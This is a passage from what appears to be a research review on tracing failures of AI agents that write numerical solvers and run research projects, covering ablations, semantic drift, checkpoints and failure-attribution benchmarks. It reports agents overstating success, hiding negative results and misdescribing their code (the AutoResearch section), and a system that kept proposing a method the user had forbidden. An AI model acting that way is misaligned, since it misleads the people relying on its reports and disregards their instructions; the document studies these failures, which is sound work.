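| Claude Opus 4.6 | Plain | 26.7% | 22.0% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AutoPDE | 62.3% | 54.5% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | Plain | 61.8% | 38.2% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 | AutoPDE | 64.4% | 54.5% | 85% |

With AutoPDE, Claude and GPT-5.1 reach the same pass rate, but their gains come from different improvements. Nearly all of Claude's gain comes from programs that now run to completion. The number of GPT-5.1 programs that run hardly changes, and the gain comes from programs that are more accurate or faster. The overall pass rate doesn't show that AutoPDE fixed a different problem in each model.

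Dong and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time, using Claude and 107 problems from four difficult families.

| Version | Ran to completion | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 62 | 52 |
| No diagnosis card | 51 | 42 |
| No method card or notes | 23 | 15 |
| No trial runs | 61 | 40 |

Removing both the method card and the notes caused the largest drop in passes, but this doesn't clearly show that method matters most, because 39 fewer programs ran to completion, which alone could account for almost the entire drop. The notes describe common pitfalls and how to treat boundaries as well as which method to use, so they may also have prevented coding mistakes. Removing only the card would have been more informative.

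The result for the trial runs is easier to interpret. Without them, only one fewer program ran, but 12 fewer passed. The programs that ran but failed must have been too inaccurate or too slow. Since the trial runs mainly adjust numerical settings, this is fairly clear evidence that the first choice of settings is often poor. For problems with manufactured solutions, though, the prompt included the exact solution, so the agent could measure its true error during tuning, which a user with a new problem could not do.

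Writing down a method can also lower the pass rate. On 50 problems based on Poisson's equation, which has a standard textbook method, a single call to Claude Opus 4.6 passed all 50. AutoPDE passed 42 with the same model, and its other eight programs didn't run to completion.

### Correct stabilisation and no result

Dong and colleagues draw their main evidence for faulty decisions from convection–diffusion problems, in which a flow carries a substance along while it spreads. When the flow is strong compared with the spreading, the solution can have very thin layers, and standard methods produce false ripples. The usual remedy, stabilisation, adds a little artificial spreading along the flow.

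With Claude Opus 4.6, almost all the programs for strong flows included stabilisation, whichever scaffold wrote them. Yet the plain scaffold, OpenHands and single calls to the model passed none of the strong-flow problems, while AutoPDE passed 30% to 44%, depending on the strength of the flow. According to the paper, this is because the amount of stabilisation, the grid spacing and the order of the elements have to fit together, and only AutoPDE often got the combination right.

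The failures look more like the result of a mistake that Claude's programs had in common, perhaps in how they read the problem or wrote the output, than of a badly matched combination. A bad match would normally give an inaccurate answer, but none of the convection–diffusion programs from those three setups ran to completion. Single calls to Claude also produced no running programs for the 40 heat-flow problems, which are among the easiest, although 16 of its 18 programs for viscous flow ran. GPT-5.1, in the same plain scaffold, got 28 of 42 convection–diffusion programs to run. The error messages would probably settle the question, but the paper doesn't report them.

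The worked example in the paper has a similar difficulty. The agent's diagnosis card predicts a layer, which would be about 0.01/14.1 ≈ 0.0007 wide given the spreading coefficient of 0.01 and the flow velocity of (10, 10). The grid spacing is 0.01, about 14 times that width, yet the solver's error was only 5.85 × 10⁻⁷.

That accuracy would be practically impossible if the solution contained the layer. According to the card, the problem has a manufactured solution, which was almost certainly smooth. If so, the agent planned for a layer that wasn't there, and we can learn little from its success about whether the planning helped.

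### Current models on harder tasks

Most of these experiments used models that have since been replaced. *WorldSolver* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence. Its benchmark has 168 tasks based on computer graphics papers, such as simulating smoke, cloth or colliding balls. The agent receives a description and a fixed scene, and must choose the physical model, derive the numerical method and write the solver without an existing simulation engine. The score combines a language model's assessment of the simulation video with checks that the simulation obeys physical laws, such as conservation of mass.

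All seven models submitted a solver for at least 88% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's solvers produced valid output on 82% of tasks and scored at least 60 out of 100 on 41%. Claude Opus 5 was similar, at 79% and 37%. Kimi K2.7 Code submitted a solver for 99% of tasks, but its solvers produced valid output on only 38% of tasks and scored at least 60 on 8%.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi tend to fail at different points. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored below 60 on a task, its solver still ran about 70% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for Kimi. *PDEAgent-Bench* found the same pattern among earlier models. The weaker models' failures came mostly from programs that didn't run, while more of the stronger models' failures came from programs that ran but were inaccurate or slow.

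In a simulation of a Newton's cradle, where a swinging ball should knock out only the ball at the far end, Kimi's solver made several of the middle balls swing as well. The agent may have chosen a poor model of the collisions or coded a good one incorrectly, and the video and score would look the same either way. Failures like this therefore don't show that the best models now fail mainly because they choose poor methods.

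The execution failures are ambiguous too. Jiang and colleagues told the agents to check that the code compiled, then correct errors found by inspecting it, in at most two rounds. Agents that could run their solvers freely would probably have fixed more of the crashes. The benchmark also stops any solver after ten minutes, so a correct method that is too slow counts as an execution failure. The paper acknowledges that the threshold of 60 is arbitrary.

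### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies varies the method and the code independently on the same problems. A direct test would run each problem in three ways:

- The agent chooses the method and writes the code.
- An expert supplies the method and the agent writes the code.
- The agent chooses the method and an expert writes the code.

Suppose the agent solves 50 of 100 problems alone, 60 with the expert's method and 75 with the expert's code. If the expert could solve all 100, then 10 failures came only from the method and 25 only from the code. The other 15 involved both, so fixing only one would not have been enough. Studies that assign each failure to a single cause would miss these 15.

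An agent may also succeed on a second attempt by chance, so the experiment would need several runs per problem and a comparison group in which the agent tries again without help.

The expert's help could also bias the result. If the expert supplies a method that is easier to program, some coding failures will disappear and be mistaken for failures of method. An expert who implements a vague plan has to fill the gaps and may improve the method in the process. AutoPDE's method card, for example, lists the type of element and the solver but not the grid spacing. To prevent this, the plan would have to specify every setting that affects the result.

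Exchanging plans between models would be a less expensive start than paying experts to write hundreds of solvers. With AutoPDE, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 44% of the viscous flow problems and GPT-5.1 passed 22%. If GPT-5.1 did as well as Claude when given Claude's completed cards and settings, its own choices would probably be the problem. If its pass rate stayed at 22%, the code would be the more likely cause.

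I suspect that where failures start depends on the model and the library. Coding mistakes seem to cause most failures with weak models and unfamiliar libraries. AutoPDE's trial runs suggest that poor numerical settings are a substantial cause when strong models use a familiar library. There is much less evidence that strong models often choose a fundamentally wrong method. The reaction–diffusion result is the clearest example.

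## Tracing a result back to proposal, implementation or diagnosis

Experiments on many runs can show which stage fails most often, but an autonomous system halfway through a job has only one poor result to work from. It must decide whether to choose another method, correct the code or reconsider its interpretation of the result, and a wrong decision wastes at least one more run.

### What the system has to record

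To trace a failure to a stage, a system needs four records of each attempt: the proposed method, the code that ran, the measurements and the verdict. For example, the rod solver that sets the right-hand temperature to zero one grid point too early has a measured convergence order of 1. This could mean that the agent chose a first-order scheme or miscoded a second-order one. If the recorded plan specifies a second-order scheme with zero temperature at x = 1, the fault is in the code. If the verdict then recommends a fourth-order scheme, the diagnosis is also wrong.

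The plan is most useful as a list of separate choices, because the system can then change one and keep the rest. GRAFT-ATHENA's list for the Apollo capsule included polynomials of degree 4, a limiter that keeps pressure and density positive, a fixed mesh and a particular time-stepping scheme. Free text is harder to compare because it may use different names for the same thing. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), for example, describes a platform on which industrial AI agents could call the same part of a factory "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area".

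The record also has to include the method's settings. *Learning to Choose* (Loachamin-Suntaxi, Lazar and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for sensitivity analysis, which estimates how much each uncertain input of a model contributes to the variation in its output. In three sessions on the same 15-input problem, one method, which fits a polynomial to the model, earned rewards of 60.8, 68.8 and 49.8 with the same number of samples. In the last session the polynomial had degree 3, although degree 4 had worked, and all 15 inputs came out equally important. If the record left out the degree, the method would seem unreliable when the fault was in the setting.

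GRAFT-ATHENA's memory stores the problem, method, measurements and reward. Toscano and colleagues say this is not enough to work out what would have happened if the system had made a different choice. That would also require the code edits, random seeds, rejected alternatives and computing environment. Without the seed, for example, a rerun with one choice changed also uses different random numbers, and either change could explain a different result.

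*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research system that saves the agents' conversations, the intermediate results and the run's configuration for every query. It also keeps the code under version control and labels each change with the step that made it, so a reviewer can see which lines changed between two results.

### A spectral solver with too few modes

In one GRAFT-ATHENA project, the system named a cause, changed very little else and got the improvement it expected. The project was the spectral network for Burgers' equation that the user had preferred to the rubric's first choice. The solver writes the solution as a sum of N sine waves, called modes,

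u(t, x) = b₁(t) sin(πx) + b₂(t) sin(2πx) + … + b_N(t) sin(Nπx),

and trains a neural network to produce the coefficients bₙ(t). Each coefficient has its own equation, and the training loss is a weighted average of the squared residuals of these N equations.

The first run used 48 modes. The loss fell to 8.3 × 10⁻¹³, but the relative L2 error was 1.1 × 10⁻³. Part of this gap arises because the loss is squared. The typical residual is about 10⁻⁶, which is still a thousand times smaller than the error.

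The loss did not reflect the error because it covers only the 48 modes in the sum, and the true solution has a thin, steep layer that needs more. A network can satisfy all 48 equations almost perfectly and still lack everything from mode 49 onwards. Similarly, the nine temperatures of the rod satisfied their nine equations but were off by 0.0083.

The loss had also stopped falling, which often means that training has stalled, but the diagnosing agent rejected this explanation after looking at the last coefficient, b₄₈. Its square was about 10⁻⁷, so b₄₈ was about 3 × 10⁻⁴, and the modes just beyond it were probably not negligible either. The agent found no reason to blame the optimiser, network size or loss weighting. It prescribed 96 modes and raised the number of grid points used to compute the product of u and its slope from 192 to 320. With every other choice unchanged, the error fell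 by a factor of about 170, to 6.6 × 10⁻⁶.

This is good evidence for the diagnosis because the other explanations would have produced different results. If the optimiser had stalled, doubling the number of coefficients it had to find would hardly have helped. If sine waves had been the wrong choice, as they can be for a solution with a true jump, doubling the number of waves would have reduced the error by a factor of only about 1.4.

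The error sizes also fit this explanation. A 170-fold drop over 48 modes means that each extra mode removes about 10% of the remaining error. If the coefficients beyond b₄₈ shrink at that rate, they add up to about 6 × 10⁻⁴, the same order of magnitude as the error in the first run. Toscano and colleagues then varied the number of modes up to 128 and found that the error fell exponentially, so the improvement did not come from one lucky run.

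However, the experiment changed both the number of modes and the number of grid points. There must be more than three times as many grid points as modes to keep high modes in the product from being mistaken for low ones. With 96 modes, the system needed more than 288 points, so it had to increase the original 192. But 48 modes require only 145 points, so 192 were enough and adding more should have made no difference. A run with 48 modes and 320 points would test whether the extra points matter, and might also reveal a mistake in the code that computes the product.

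Which stage was at fault is also debatable. The Advisor classified the number of modes as an implementation detail, but the code followed the plan, and the plan asked for too few modes, so the fault was in the proposal. The label matters because GRAFT-ATHENA's tree of choices didn't change between the two runs. If the memory keeps only the path through that tree, it won't record that a future run should start with 96 modes instead of 48.

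After the second run, the Advisor asked for more training. That request fits less well with the later tests, in which the error kept falling as modes were added, with no sign that the optimiser was limiting accuracy. The extra training may have been unnecessary, unless those tests already used it.

This case was fairly easy because having too few modes is a well-known problem with a well-known symptom, and a user guided the run one stage at a time. Checking the last coefficient would carry over to harder problems because, unlike measuring the error, it didn't require a reference solution.

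An earlier mistake in the same project would have been harder to trace. The first written derivation had the wrong sign in the viscous term, which would have made the waves grow instead of fade. A critic agent found the error before anyone wrote code. If the critic had missed it, the solution would have blown up even though the code matched the plan.

### How semantic drift corrupts the credit

The diagnosis of the spectral solver assumes that the code implemented the recorded method. In semantic drift, the code implements a different method, so the system attributes that method's results to the recorded one.

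Suppose method A is worth a reward of 80 and method B is worth 40, but 30% of the runs labelled A actually carry out B. The average reward credited to A is

0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68.

A third method worth 70 would now look better than A, although it is 10 points worse. More runs don't correct this, because A's average settles at 68.

If 30% of the runs labelled B also carry out A, B is credited with 52, and the gap between the two methods shrinks from 40 points to 16. The number of runs needed to tell two methods apart grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the system would need at least six times as many.

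Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues describe the damage from drift in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing the chosen method reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Suppose the system chooses methods A and B equally often and each outcome shows clearly which method ran. Without drift, the mutual information is one bit. If the code runs B in 30% of the cases where the system chose A, it falls to 0.49 bits. If the code always runs B, it is zero, and the system can't learn anything about its choices from the outcomes.

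### Checkpoints between agents

Their system, like ATHENA, chooses methods by trial and error. It passes each choice through several agents before any code runs. To catch drift, their paper proposes semantic checkpoints, which compare what one agent produced with how the next agent interpreted it.

| Handover | What is compared | If the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Request to problem description | The user's message and the structured description | Read the request again |
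| Description to proposal | The proposed method and the description | Propose again |
| Proposal to template | The method and the example code retrieved for it | Warn the coding agent |
| Proposal to coding plan | The method and the planned changes to the code | Plan again |
| Proposal to finished code | The method and the code | Rewrite the code |
| Results to verdict | The written diagnosis and the measurements | Warn the diagnosing agent |
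| One attempt to the next | The new method and the previous one | Warn if they are too similar |

Another checkpoint compares the whole problem with earlier ones, to decide how widely to explore.

For most of these comparisons, a small language model turns each text into a list of 384 numbers, and the system computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The cosine is 1 when the two lists are identical and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. The thresholds start low, between 0.25 and 0.35, and adjust during a session. They cannot fall below a floor, chosen so that a passing pair is more alike than two unrelated texts from the same field.

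Passing therefore shows that two texts cover related topics, but not that they agree. For example, "use the Sobol method" and "do not use the Sobol method" share nearly all their words. A separate agent, the Inspector, applies a stricter test to the finished code. Its checklist for each method includes the library routine the code must call and the results the code must read.

In the main experiment, the user asked for a sensitivity analysis of a model with four inputs. The user explicitly ruled out the Sobol method, which splits the variance of the output among the inputs, and suggested alternatives such as Chatterjee's rank-based method. Most of the system's example code used Sobol, so the request was likely to cause trouble. Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues ran the system three times without the checkpoints and three times with them.

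| Checkpoints | Method proposed | Method in the code | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Sobol | Chatterjee | 82 |
| Off | Sobol | Sobol | 74 |
| Off | Sobol | Morris | 61 |
| On | Sobol | Sobol | 80 |
| On | Sobol | Sobol | 70 |
| On | Sobol | Sobol | 53 |

The code matched the proposal in all three runs with checkpoints and in only one of the three without. In the first run, the system attributed to Sobol's method the 82 points that came from Chatterjee's. These results show that drift happens, but they are weak evidence that checkpoints prevent it. If four of six runs match, all three checkpoint runs would be among them by chance one time in five.

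The table also shows a worse problem, which is that the system proposed Sobol every time even though the user had forbidden it. The only run that used a method the user had suggested was one where the code had drifted from its proposal. In the first run with checkpoints, the proposal check flagged Sobol, but the system proposed it again and carried on. The checkpoints kept the code faithful to a proposal that was already wrong, and the reward of 80 does not reflect this.

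In another experiment, Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues introduced the drift themselves. After the system had chosen Sobol for a problem with eight inputs, they changed the name in its plan to Morris, a method that needs less computation but only ranks the inputs roughly. With the check on the finished code switched off, the Morris program ran without an error and received a reward of 7. The diagnosing agent noticed that the wrong method had run, but the system still penalised Sobol. It later reached 93.6 with a different method.

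With the check switched on, the system caught the mismatch, rewrote the code and scored 95.2 on the first attempt. But the new code used the polynomial method, which estimates the same quantities as Sobol in a different way. The user got a good answer, but if the system credited the 95.2 to Sobol, the credit was wrong again. Each condition had only one run, and the scoring looks unreliable, since the accuracy part of the successful run's reward was 43.67 out of a stated maximum of 35.

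A simpler remedy, which would have fixed the credit in both experiments, is to record which method the code carried out and reward that method instead of the proposed one. In the example with A and B, this restores the averages to 80 and 40 without extra runs. Checkpoints can still catch a mismatch before a compute-heavy simulation starts.

The same system has a rule that creates a similar error. When a program fails because it requests a nonexistent result from the library, the system sets the method's reward for that attempt to zero, even though a coding mistake isn't evidence about the method. If a method that would otherwise average 80 fails this way in 10% of its runs, its average reward drops to 72. Leaving those runs out of the average would be fairer.

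### Letting explanations compete

Checking each handover can't find a fault that every stage shares, such as the wrong sign in the viscous term. To find one, a system has to reason from the results, and one result often has several possible causes. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) argues that most research agents settle on a single explanation too early, usually one that is easy to act on. The paper's system, SAGE, carries out whole research projects and can trace a failure to the research hypothesis, the design of the experiment or the code.

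SAGE sends an experiment that produces no measurements straight to a routine that repairs code. If there are measurements, it first summarises how the results changed between attempts. If a score rose by 0.10, then 0.04, then 0.01, the summary includes a decay of 1 − 0.01/0.10 = 0.9, a sign that improvement is stalling. One agent then proposes three to five explanations, each with evidence from the run, and labels each as a flaw in the method or in the experimental design. A separate critic can correct the label, and scores the severity from 0 to 1.

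SAGE uses a fixed rule to choose its next action based on the severity score of the most severe explanation. It accepts the result if the score is below 0.4, makes a small local fix from 0.4 to 0.5, revises the method or the experiment from 0.5 to 0.8, and abandons the hypothesis or completely redesigns the experiment from 0.8 up. Before SAGE abandons a hypothesis, another judge checks whether the measurements are valid. If they are valid but disappointing, SAGE revises the method instead, so that it doesn't discard a valid negative result.

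Ma and colleagues tested SAGE on 12 topics, six in machine learning and the rest in statistics, quantum computing, biology and physics. The main baseline was the same research system without SAGE's attribution method, which instead wrote a single free-form reflection after a failure. Both used the same language model, spending limits and hardware. SAGE recovered on 11 topics and the baseline on 5.

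The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the competing explanations. SAGE made up to three attempts at refinement on each topic, while the rival made at most two, and SAGE also had a routine for repairing code. On four of the topics where the rival failed, its program had a syntax error, stopped after 0.03 seconds, printed only its settings or left out the models it was supposed to test. A repair routine might have fixed most of these without any competing explanations. Two more of the rival's failures came from infrastructure faults. Without those two topics, SAGE succeeded on 9 of 10 and the rival on 5 of 10.

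A further test separates the effects of SAGE's parts more clearly. A language-model judge scored SAGE's papers from 0 to 6 out of 10 when only code repair was left, from 3 to 7 with a single explanation instead of several, and from 5 to 8 with the full system. This suggests that the competing explanations improve the result. But the figures are rough, and the full system's range doesn't match the main results, in which one paper scored 4 and SAGE produced no paper on one topic.

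Ma and colleagues count a topic as "recovered" if the experiment produced at least one relevant measurement, even an incorrect one. Of the 11 recovered topics, only four passed the system's own quality checks without a warning. In a strict conference-style review, papers from both systems scored 2 or 3 out of 10.

They also compared SAGE's complete projects, including code and results, with those of AI-Scientist-v2, another autonomous research system. SAGE scored 52.0 out of 100, AI-Scientist-v2 48.2 and the main rival 24.8. Topics without a paper scored zero, and the main rival produced only six papers. Those six averaged about 50, compared with about 57 for SAGE's eleven papers, so most of SAGE's lead over the main rival came from finishing more papers.

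SAGE also has no label for code that runs but is wrong. Once an experiment produces numbers, SAGE can attribute a failure only to the method or the experimental design. On one statistics topic, supposedly different test conditions gave results that were identical to the last bit, which strongly suggests a coding fault, but SAGE responded by revising the method. Such a revision involves rewriting code, so it may fix the fault, but the failure will still be recorded as a problem with the method.

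### When the diagnosis is the fault

Neither team measured how often its system identified the right cause. Both judged the diagnosis mainly by whether the next attempt went better, but a fix can improve the result despite a wrong diagnosis or fail despite a correct one.

SAGE's diagnoses often seem doubtful. Its critic called for abandoning the hypothesis 14 times, and the judge of the measurements overruled it 11 times. At least one of the two was wrong in many of these cases, but nobody established which. The critic's severity scores also added little to its label of the flaw, since nearly all were either 0.72 for design flaws or above 0.95 for method flaws.

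On the biology topic, SAGE compared ways of predicting bacterial growth, but its measure failed to distinguish between them. SAGE revised the experimental design three times without fixing the underlying defect, yet the topic counts as one of the 11 recoveries. The defect may have remained because the diagnosis was wrong, the new design was inadequate or the code didn't follow the design. Comparing the final code with the final design would at least show whether the last explanation is right.

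A diagnosis can also report measurements accurately but misinterpret them. In the run by Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues that drifted to Chatterjee's method, the diagnosing agent reported an importance of −0.002 for one input. It called this critical because the true value can't be negative, but an estimate can be. With 10,000 samples, the estimate for an input with no influence typically varies by about 0.006 either side of zero, so −0.002 is within the noise. The paper calls this analysis accurate. The checkpoint on verdicts would probably not have helped, because the numbers in the diagnosis were correct. In another test, the same agent saw small negative values from the Sobol method and correctly attributed them to noise. ATHENA likewise misread its results when it rejected wavelets after one badly tuned attempt.

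Planting known faults would be a more direct test of diagnosis. A researcher could take a working solver and, in separate copies, flip a sign in the plan, flip the same sign in the code only, or leave both correct and corrupt the measurements. All three might produce similar plots, but the researcher would know the cause of each and could easily calculate the share the agent diagnosed correctly. The test would also show whether the agent needs the plan and the code or can diagnose the faults from the log alone.

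A check that takes less work is for a running system to repeat an attempt unchanged and see how much the result varies. Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues' system used Sobol with 25,000 samples in three sessions on the 15-input problem, and the rewards were 64.2, 56.6 and 64.8. The best reward in each session rose from 64.2 to 68.8 and then 75.5, which the paper attributes to learning rather than luck. But rewards for identical choices differed by up to about 8 points, so the first of those gains could easily be noise, and so could a 5-point gain after a fix.

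## Whether failures can be located by reading the agent's log

An agent's log records the messages it wrote, the tools it called and what those tools returned. If a reader could tell from the log alone where a run went wrong, a system would not need another run to test each possible explanation. Most research on this concerns general-purpose agents that search the web, write software or handle customer requests, but recent studies also cover scientific work.

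### The decisive error

The task is to take the log of a failed run and name the decisive error and the agent that made it. For a run with steps s₁, …, s_T, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, define the decisive error as step

t* = min { t : s_t is wrong, and correcting it and continuing from there leads to success }.

Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a method names exactly t*. Agent accuracy is the share in which it names the right agent, even if it picks the wrong step. The two can differ widely. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a set of long logs, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time and the right step 36% of the time. Naming the right team is enough to identify the stage in a system like GRAFT-ATHENA, which has a separate team for each stage, but if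 a single agent does everything, the stage has to be identified from the step.

The decisive error can come after the first mistake and before the failure becomes visible. Suppose an agent working on the rod problem types π instead of π² at step 3 and corrects it at step 4. At step 7 it sets the right-hand temperature to zero one grid point too early, and at step 12 it reports temperatures that are off by up to 0.31. The first mistake is at step 3, the decisive error at step 7 and the symptom at step 12.

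Automated methods can attribute a failure to a later step than the one that caused it. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, describe a run in which an agent treated a PDF as downloaded when it was not, and planned its work around the missing file. Their method attributed the failure to step 51, where a safety filter blocked the agent, although the run had become unrecoverable well before that.

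### Reading, checking and tracing

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the task and a benchmark, Who&When, which contains annotated failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper tested three ways of using a language model to find the error in a log. The model can read the whole log at once and name a step. It can read one step at a time and decide after each whether the error has occurred. Or it can decide which half of the log contains the error and repeat this on that half until one step is left, which takes about five questions for a log of 30 steps. The paper concluded that the task was very difficult, and later methods give the model more help.

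AgentRx, built by Barke and colleagues, checks the log against explicit rules. A language model writes some rules once, from the tools' specifications and any policy document, and adds others at each step based on what has happened so far. In one example, a shop assistant looks up a product and tells the customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. A rule recounts the options in the tool's reply and flags a mismatch. A judge then reads the log with the list of violations and picks the first one that could explain the failure. For a numerical solver, such a rule could recompute the convergence order quoted in a verdict.

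Giving the GPT-5 judge the violations raised its step accuracy from 29.9% to 42.7% on 39 failed shop runs, but only from 32.6% to 34.1% on 44 failed web and file tasks. The shop had a written policy, unlike the web tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

Other systems trace how an error spreads. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first writes down how the task should be solved, without looking at the intermediate steps, so that the agent's reasoning doesn't mislead it. It then picks out suspicious steps and labels how they are related. A later step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, correct it or introduce a new error. FALAT drops steps whose effects were corrected or never used, then assesses whether fixing the three most likely remaining ones would have led to the right answer.

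DeFA maps which steps used which results. In one log, the agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, overlooks *Demon Slayer* when comparing two lists at step 16, and answers five films instead of six at step 19. The table from step 12 was correct, so DeFA attributes the failure to step 16. When Deng and colleagues removed the links between steps from the final stage but kept the same candidate steps, step accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. Both FALAT and DeFA use a model to predict how a corrected run would go, without executing it.

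Researchers can also create failures with a known cause by inserting errors into successful runs and keeping the runs that then fail. This method produced 12,326 failed runs for a second benchmark, Who&When Pro, according to *ReCast* (2026). AgenTracer uses inserted errors and reruns to make training data for a model that reads logs.

*DoVer* (2025) describes a system that tests its explanations by changing the suspect step and rerunning the agents to see whether the result improves. GRAFT-ATHENA did much the same with the spectral solver.

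### How often the methods find the right step

Deng and colleagues compared several of these methods using the same language model, GLM-5.2, on all 184 Who&When logs and on 300 text logs from Who&When Pro.

| Method | Who&When: right agent | Who&When: right step | Who&When: within one step | Who&When Pro: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 69.7% |
| One step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
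| Halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% | 64.3% |
| AgentRx | 59.8% | 38.6% | 51.6% | 68.0% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% | 80.3% |

On Who&When, a model that reads the whole log at once rarely identifies the exact step, but it comes within one step almost half the time. Much of DeFA's lead therefore comes from choosing correctly between neighbouring steps. That precision matters if one step is the plan and the next is the code, but it matters less to a programmer who will read the surrounding steps anyway.

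Length is a bigger problem. On Who&When logs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the right step only 17% of the time.

Every method does much better on Who&When Pro. An inserted error may be easier to spot because the rest of the run was good enough to succeed. Another possible reason is that some of the original Who&When labels are wrong. Barke and colleagues found a run in which the agents recovered from the labelled error by switching from a web browser to a file reader. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, likewise argue that the labels usually mark the first possible mistake, which a capable agent may later repair. People assigned these labels by reading the logs, so a high score on Who&When shows agreement with human readers but doesn't prove that the steps a method identifies were decisive.

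Other teams report results separately for the two parts of Who&When, which are 126 logs from automatically generated systems and 58 longer logs from hand-built ones. The table gives step accuracy. AgentScope, built by Bi and colleagues, checks a structured version of the log for ten kinds of failure.

| Method | Model | Automatically generated | Hand-built |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentScope | Best of GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77.8% | 34.5% |
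| FALAT | MiniMax 2.5 (left), DeepSeek V3.2 (right) | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Direct question | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Direct question | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |

If one model produced both of AgentScope's results, AgentScope found the right step in 118 of 184 logs (64%), more than DeFA did. Deng and colleagues didn't include AgentScope in their comparison.

The last two rows come from Zheng and colleagues, who simply asked each model to identify the failing step. These newer models did at least as well as FALAT with older ones. But the percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 logs, in which case one log changes a score in the last column by 3.6 points.

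A model's internal activations may also contain more information about where a run failed than its answer does. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of small open models as they processed the logs. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the automatically generated logs, compared with 14% for the best of three prompting methods. Unlike the prompted model, the classifier was trained on labelled logs, so part of the gain may come from having learned where the labelled errors tend to occur.

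### A hundred research projects

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight combinations of model and scaffold on 100 tasks based on published research. In each of the 800 runs, the agent planned a study, searched the literature, wrote and ran code, analysed the results, wrote a report and reviewed it. Experts read complete runs and grouped the failures into 45 patterns, which they sorted by the stage where each appears and by its cause. A judging agent then applied this scheme to every run and found 12,712 failures, about 16 per run.

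| Underlying cause | Share of instances | A common pattern, with the share of runs that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts, overclaiming and concealment | 33.5% | Overstating success and hiding negative results (78%) |
| Claims without support in the code, data or literature | 31.0% | Drawing a conclusion that the method doesn't support (78%) |
| Shallow reasoning and failure to change course | 27.6% | Finding a critical flaw and reporting the result unchanged (83%) |
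| Engineering faults | 7.9% | Crashes and numerical instability (26th of the 45 patterns) |

In 72% of runs the code did something other than what the agent claimed. The scheme classes this semantic drift as an unsupported claim rather than an engineering fault, so the small share of engineering faults does not mean that the code was usually right. The counts by stage do not show where failures start, because each failure is assigned to the stage where it becomes visible. A typical run contains about 16 instances of failure, none of them marked as the decisive error, so the study shows which failures are common but not which ones ruined the result.

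A comparison on 50 expert-labelled runs suggests that a judge needs more than the agent's transcript. Claude Opus 5, reading only the transcript in a single call, found 64% of the patterns the experts had marked. A judging agent that could also open the code, data and reports found 81%. Chance-corrected agreement with the experts rose from 0.53 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The judging agent also had to follow a detailed rubric, and an automatic checker made it redo weak analyses, so access to files may not explain the whole improvement. Still, a judge is unlikely to notice that a report contradicts the saved results unless it opens them.

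### A geochemistry calculation, replayed

*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) examined a much shorter sequence of steps. PHREEQC is a program that computes the chemistry of water, such as its acidity after a mineral dissolves in it. For each of 200 multiple-choice questions, an agent had to write an input file, run the program, find the right quantity in the output and choose an answer.

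An expert reviewed all 55 of GPT-5.4's wrong answers in one run of the benchmark. In 35 of them, the agent set up the wrong simulation, and it was confident in 33 of those. In another 12, the right value was in the output but the agent didn't use it. Four errors resulted from numerical precision, three from simulations that failed, and one from a missing question. The 12 cases of unused values, about a fifth of the failures, belong to the diagnosis stage, and most of the rest arose earlier. The input file contains both the choice of model and its implementation, so the expert couldn't separate errors in one from errors in the other.

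The study also compared pasting the report into the conversation with giving the agent a table of contents and having it open the report itself. GPT-5.1's accuracy was 63.5% with the pasted report and 54.0% with the table of contents. GPT-5.2's was 61.5% and 54.0%. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to these weaker models being unable to navigate a structured report.

Three months later, an overlapping team revised that explanation in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026). PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so the team could rerun all 11,007 simulations that the agents had started. For each attempt at a numerical question, they checked whether any simulation had produced the right value, whether the agent had seen that value, and whether the agent had then chosen the matching answer.

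The GPT models never opened the report in 42% to 60% of attempts with the table of contents. They mostly read an output file they had defined themselves, which gave the same value with more digits, and they often cut off the extra digits instead of rounding. In one case, GPT-5.1 turned 2.75065 into 2.750, one of the wrong options, when the right answer was 2.751.

The table shows GPT-5.2's results on the 137 numerical questions. The last column is the product of the other three.

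| How the agent got the report | Right value computed | Seen, if computed | Chosen, if seen | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted into the conversation | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% | 59.8% |
| Table of contents | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% | 46.7% |
| Table of contents, told to round correctly | 66.4% | 89.0% | 81.5% | 48.2% |
| Table of contents, told to answer from the report | 63.1% | 95.4% | 98.8% | 59.5% |

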